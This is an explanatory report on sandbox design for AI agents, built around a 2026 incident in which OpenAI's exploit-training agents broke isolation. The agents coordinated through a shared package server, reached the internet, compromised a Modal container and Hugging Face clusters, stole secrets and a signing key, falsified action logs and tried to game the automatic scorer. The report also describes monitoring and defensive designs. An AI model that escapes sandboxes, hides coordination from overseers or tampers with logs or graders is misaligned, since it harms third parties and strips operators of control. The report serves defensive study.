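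That credential was meant for tasks such as storing finished container images, but an internal workflow system also accepted it. The attackers found a copy of Railway's source code in that system, which led them to a badly configured login and then to a machine that could decrypt customers' environment variables. Up to 100,000 customer workspaces may have been affected, and the attackers or people who bought the stolen keys ran up about $740,000 in AI charges. Railway could not have patched the first flaw in advance, but it could have closed the attackers' route to other customers' keys by making the build credential work only with the image store.

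## AI agents as workloads

An AI agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one, whereas malicious code in a training package follows a plan its author wrote in advance. The agent may probe the systems around it even when its owner is honest and its task is legitimate, as ROME did on Alibaba's training servers. The best-documented case began inside OpenAI's research network and reached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026.

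### What changes when the workload chooses its actions

An operator can usually find out what a workload will do by asking its owner, reading its code or watching an earlier run. These methods reveal much less about an agent, because it writes new code during each run and its owner doesn't know in advance what that code will be.

A faulty task can lead an agent to probe its environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training were especially likely to explore and exploit their surroundings when a tool or connection they expected was missing. The incident arose from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the set but 93 percent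 of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The chance that at least one run finds a hole also grows with the number of runs, as with a scan from many servers. A hole that only one run in a thousand would find has about a 70 percent chance of being found in 1,200 runs, and is almost certain to be found in 20,000. These figures assume that the runs don't communicate. If they do, all of them can use a hole that one finds. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests.

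Agents can also keep trying after many failures. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, but together they gradually opened a route. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason about a task, the more likely they were to join the others.

### The isolation OpenAI intended

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched them under central rules. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability to attack software.

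Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, to keep containers from contacting public package sites directly. The server fetched packages from the internet, which made it an exception to the isolation. Many runs shared the server and, until July, the credentials for it.

### From one run to another company

The table gives the main events in universal time, mostly from OpenAI's report.

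| Date in 2026 | What happened | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving messages for each other on the package server | Between runs |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package server | Outbound |
| 26 June–5 July | Agents gained administrator rights on the server and overloaded it, and OpenAI took it offline | Package server |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board | Outbound, and between runs |
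| 9 July | Agents took over a container that another company's customer was running | That customer's application |
| 11–12 July | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator rights over a cluster | Hugging Face's job boundary |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the agents off, and agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server | Package server |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research network, and OpenAI began stopping the tests | Container, and access to credentials |

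The rebuilt package server had been running for less than two days when an agent first reached the internet through it.

The container that the agents took over on 9 July was on Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. It belonged to a customer who had left an application open to the internet without a login. The agents gained root inside the container and used it as a base for the rest of the attack. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". If so, Modal's tenant boundary held throughout, but it did not protect Hugging Face.

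Hugging Face processes datasets that the public uploads. The agents published malicious datasets that made a processing server disclose its secrets and then run the agents' code. OpenAI counts 41 affected processing servers. Credentials on these servers gave access to other systems, and in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one container to administrative and host-level access across several clusters. They also copied four private code repositories. As with the training jobs described earlier, the weakness was that a program handling strangers' files could reach credentials for much more than its own work.

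With this access, the agents could have done more damage to customers than they did. They read the contents of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### Dates and counts that seem to disagree

Accounts of the attack differ partly because each company could see a different part of it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* begins its timeline at 02:28 on 9 July, because the company recovered logs from the container at Modal. The agents did not get anything out of Hugging Face's own servers until 04:38 on 11 July. The last recorded action came about 2.4 days later, at 14:14 on 13 July. This is consistent with the "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure that Hugging Face reports in the opening skybrian quotes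 in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's report is inconsistent about two dates. Its narrative begins on 8 May, when a failed attempt to reach the internet left a file on the package server, but its list of events includes an agent writing a file there on 20 April. Its introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July, the day OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face, but according to the list, staff stopped test runs at 17:37 on 19 July.

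The main counts measure different things:

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 17,613 | Attackers' actions that Hugging Face recovered |
| More than 70,000 | Messages and files that agents put on the main message board |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used that board between 8 and 13 July |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, gave the first figure as "more than 17,000". At the time, the company did not know whose agents they were.

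The accounts also differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred from the commands that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence on this point because they could read the models' written reasoning. They conclude that most of the effort went into learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could still get a passing score.

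Their investigation has limits, however. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, so the account of which controls failed inside OpenAI comes mainly from OpenAI. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) provides some outside support for that account by pointing out that JFrog credits OpenAI for eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory in its release notes.

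### Independence between runs

OpenAI meant each run to be separate, but the package server did not keep its users' activity apart, even when it worked as designed. Wijk and colleagues explain that an agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could leave entries that other agents could read.

The agents' behaviour changed once they could communicate. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. An operator who tests a single agent in an empty sandbox could therefore underestimate what a thousand agents would do together.

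OpenAI first responded on 5 and 6 July by removing the shared credentials from new runs and blocking the flaws it had found. A new message board appeared on 8 July. After the attack, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and then removed Artifactory from this research environment.

Removing the server closes the main channel between runs but doesn't make them independent. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents exchange files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. Any service where one run can write data that another can read could serve as a channel.

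The model can also carry behaviour from one period to the next. The agents that started the July board came from a model that was in training while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI's review of that training found that sharing information through improvised channels had sometimes earned a reward, which would make the behaviour more likely. Wiping a server to remove old messages doesn't remove this behaviour, because it is stored in the model's weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use and training of the model and its derivatives, and it now plans to train models to resist messages from unverified sources.

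### The package server

Besides serving downloads, the package server could connect to the internet, stored what one user requested where others could find it, and determined which software every other run received. Agents misused all three abilities. On 9 July, for example, they replaced a trusted container image in the server's cache with their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any run then used the replacement.

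OpenAI stresses that the agents relied on previously unknown flaws to escape. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, gives this less weight in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He argues that OpenAI isolated the agents but then let all of them reach one component with network access, which he calls "just bad design". He thinks designers should assume that a sandbox will eventually fail and should limit the damage in advance.

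Both descriptions are partly right. The message board required no flaw, but internet access through the server did. Only the details of the flaws were unknown. By 6 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents had used the server to reach the internet and had taken control of it. The next day, it let cyber tests resume with a repaired copy of the same server in the same position. This supports Horatau's criticism more than OpenAI's emphasis on new flaws.

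OpenAI no longer allows high-risk runs to access the internet, either directly or through another system. Firewalls outside the sandbox enforce this ban separately from the sandbox's own network rules, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these runs can still reach. Some workflows are still allowed to use a service that supplies stored internet content, though this exception is narrower than before. In May, agents used WebCache, a service meant to provide controlled web access, to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a program there. A replacement for WebCache has to prevent uploads as well as control which pages agents can read.

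Stricter limits also create a problem for agents that they don't create for ordinary workloads. If a task needs a package that the sandbox can't supply, the agent can't complete it, and OpenAI's findings suggest that agents probe more when a task is impossible. Operators therefore need to check that each task can be completed with the tools inside the sandbox, but this is hard to guarantee for thousands of automatically generated tasks.

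### Credentials in the research network

Container and network boundaries do not protect credentials held by a program that the workload can reach. On 19 July, agents took login tokens from a compromised machine and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store. OpenAI says these included credentials for its security monitoring tool. A little over an hour later, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container on the package server's cluster. Agents also changed their own network boundary by creating internet-facing entry points in OpenAI's cloud account, which may have exposed a small part of its internal systems.

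During an earlier run, agents stole the key the package server uses to sign administrators' tokens and left a copy in the server's cache. On 19 July, agents from a different model found the copy and used it to make a new administrator token. The key still worked because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft.

Some of the credentials came from outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user keys in a public dataset and shared them on the board. OpenAI could have blocked the agents' access to the keys but had no control over their publication. Hugging Face could have revoked the keys if it had found them first, so hosting companies have reason to search public files for their customers' credentials.

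OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster and added controls meant to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and introduced stricter rules on which containers may start. One of its existing limits had stopped another agent from using temporary credentials it had obtained for a single server to read secrets elsewhere in the cluster. Those credentials had too few permissions to be of much further use, however quickly the agent acted.

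### Alarms and the decision to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent use the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server to communicate, but saw no need to stop the test. The alert on 5 July led them to evidence that someone had taken over the server. OpenAI says its incident response leaders still did not understand the importance of the message board. Agents first took data from Hugging Face's servers two weeks after the June alert.

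Staff responded faster on 19 July but were still slower than the agents. The alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets and gained root access to the machine hosting the package server.

Hugging Face's own detection also seems to have had a gap. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company cut off access on the Monday. It has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion using AI models that sort security signals. When its staff submitted the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, so the staff used an open model on the company's own machines.

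OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

This claim is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitoring after learning what to look for. Earlier detection alone would also not have been enough. Staff received a useful alert in June and let the test continue, so the rule requiring a pause may matter more than the speed of the alert.

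Monitoring also needs records that the workload cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All the cases were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, but an operator should not rely on a log that passes through software an agent can take over. Network equipment outside the sandbox can supply a separate record for comparison.

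### Broken isolation and missing isolation

Isolation is *broken* when an attacker defeats an existing control, and *missing* when nobody set up the control or it didn't cover the path the workload took. Both happened in the OpenAI incident. Agents broke isolation by using a kernel flaw to escape a container, and isolation between users of the package server was missing.

Other cases from 2026 fall at different points between the two. In July Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests were misconfigured and had allowed agents to act outside them, a case of missing isolation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests, with internet access in 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues cite its report as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Testers who allow internet access get little protection from the network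 and depend on the agent to respect the limits of its task.

The September 2026 incident at OpenAI was closer to broken isolation than to missing isolation, because an agent got past a filter on name lookups. But name lookups are a well-known gap in outbound controls, so a filter that covers only some of them could also count as missing isolation. The incident shows that at least one route out remained after OpenAI announced its stricter network rules.

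Patches, a second layer of defence and quick detection help against broken isolation. Missing isolation is easier to find, because an operator can try to reach the internet, another run and the credential store from inside the sandbox before a test starts. If any of these attempts succeeds, no agent should start work in that sandbox. OpenAI plans to have its own models repeat these checks regularly.

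### Sandbox designs for agents

Since these incidents, operators and vendors have converged on a few design rules for agents. Most of the evidence for these rules comes from failures of older designs, because few operators have published attacks on the newer designs.

#### One microVM per session

Each agent session gets its own small virtual machine (microVM), which the operator destroys when the session ends. An agent that escapes its container therefore doesn't share a kernel with any other agent's processes. OpenAI made microVMs mandatory in the affected research environment on 20 July.

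Events on 9 July give this rule some support. Two agents gained root in the virtual machines around their sandboxes, but OpenAI does not report that either broke through the hypervisor. One then tried to reach the internet directly, and a firewall outside the virtual machine blocked it. The agent got out only through the package server, a shared service that let it bypass both barriers. PwnEscape shows that agents able to find new flaws may sometimes get through the virtual machine as well.

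Destroying the machine also destroys any logs kept inside it. An operator has to send the records elsewhere while the session is running.

#### Short-lived credentials

Making credentials expire when a session ends limits how later runs can use them. The package server's access tokens lasted a year, far longer than any test.

But agents act quickly. They posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after the first server leaked its secrets, so a key that lasts an hour would still have worked. Expiry also achieves little if the agent can reach the signing key and make new tokens. Narrow permissions matter more than expiry, as the refused request at Hugging Face shows. Keeping real credentials outside the sandbox, as NVIDIA's OpenShell does, is safer still. The program that holds them becomes a shared service that agents may attack, so it needs the same protection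 as a package server.

#### No shared writable state

No session should be able to change anything that another session can read. An operator can follow this rule by giving every agent the same fixed, read-only set of packages and a private space for its own files. A shared cache that stores items on request breaks the rule even if agents can only download from it, because one session's requests can change what the cache holds and other sessions can detect the change. The operator can instead give each session a separate cache, but this takes more storage and repeats downloads.

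The incident supports this rule most strongly, because the message board, the shared attack tools and the abandoned signing key all depended on shared storage. But the rule conflicts with how companies want to use agents. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to divide work among several agents and exchange results. To allow this, an operator can provide one recorded channel between agents on the same task that doesn't connect to agents on other tasks.

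#### Instructions and review by another model

OpenAI also relies on measures besides isolation. In preliminary experiments, its models attacked outside systems less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. In the runs OpenAI tested, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

Running many agents partly offsets a hundredfold reduction in the risk per run. If the chance of an agent finding and using a hole fell from one in a thousand to one in 100,000 per run, 1,200 separate runs would still have about a 1 percent chance of producing an attack, and 20,000 runs about 18 percent. Agents can also disregard instructions. ExploitGym told them to use only the specified flaw, but Wijk and colleagues found that many joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside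 their task.
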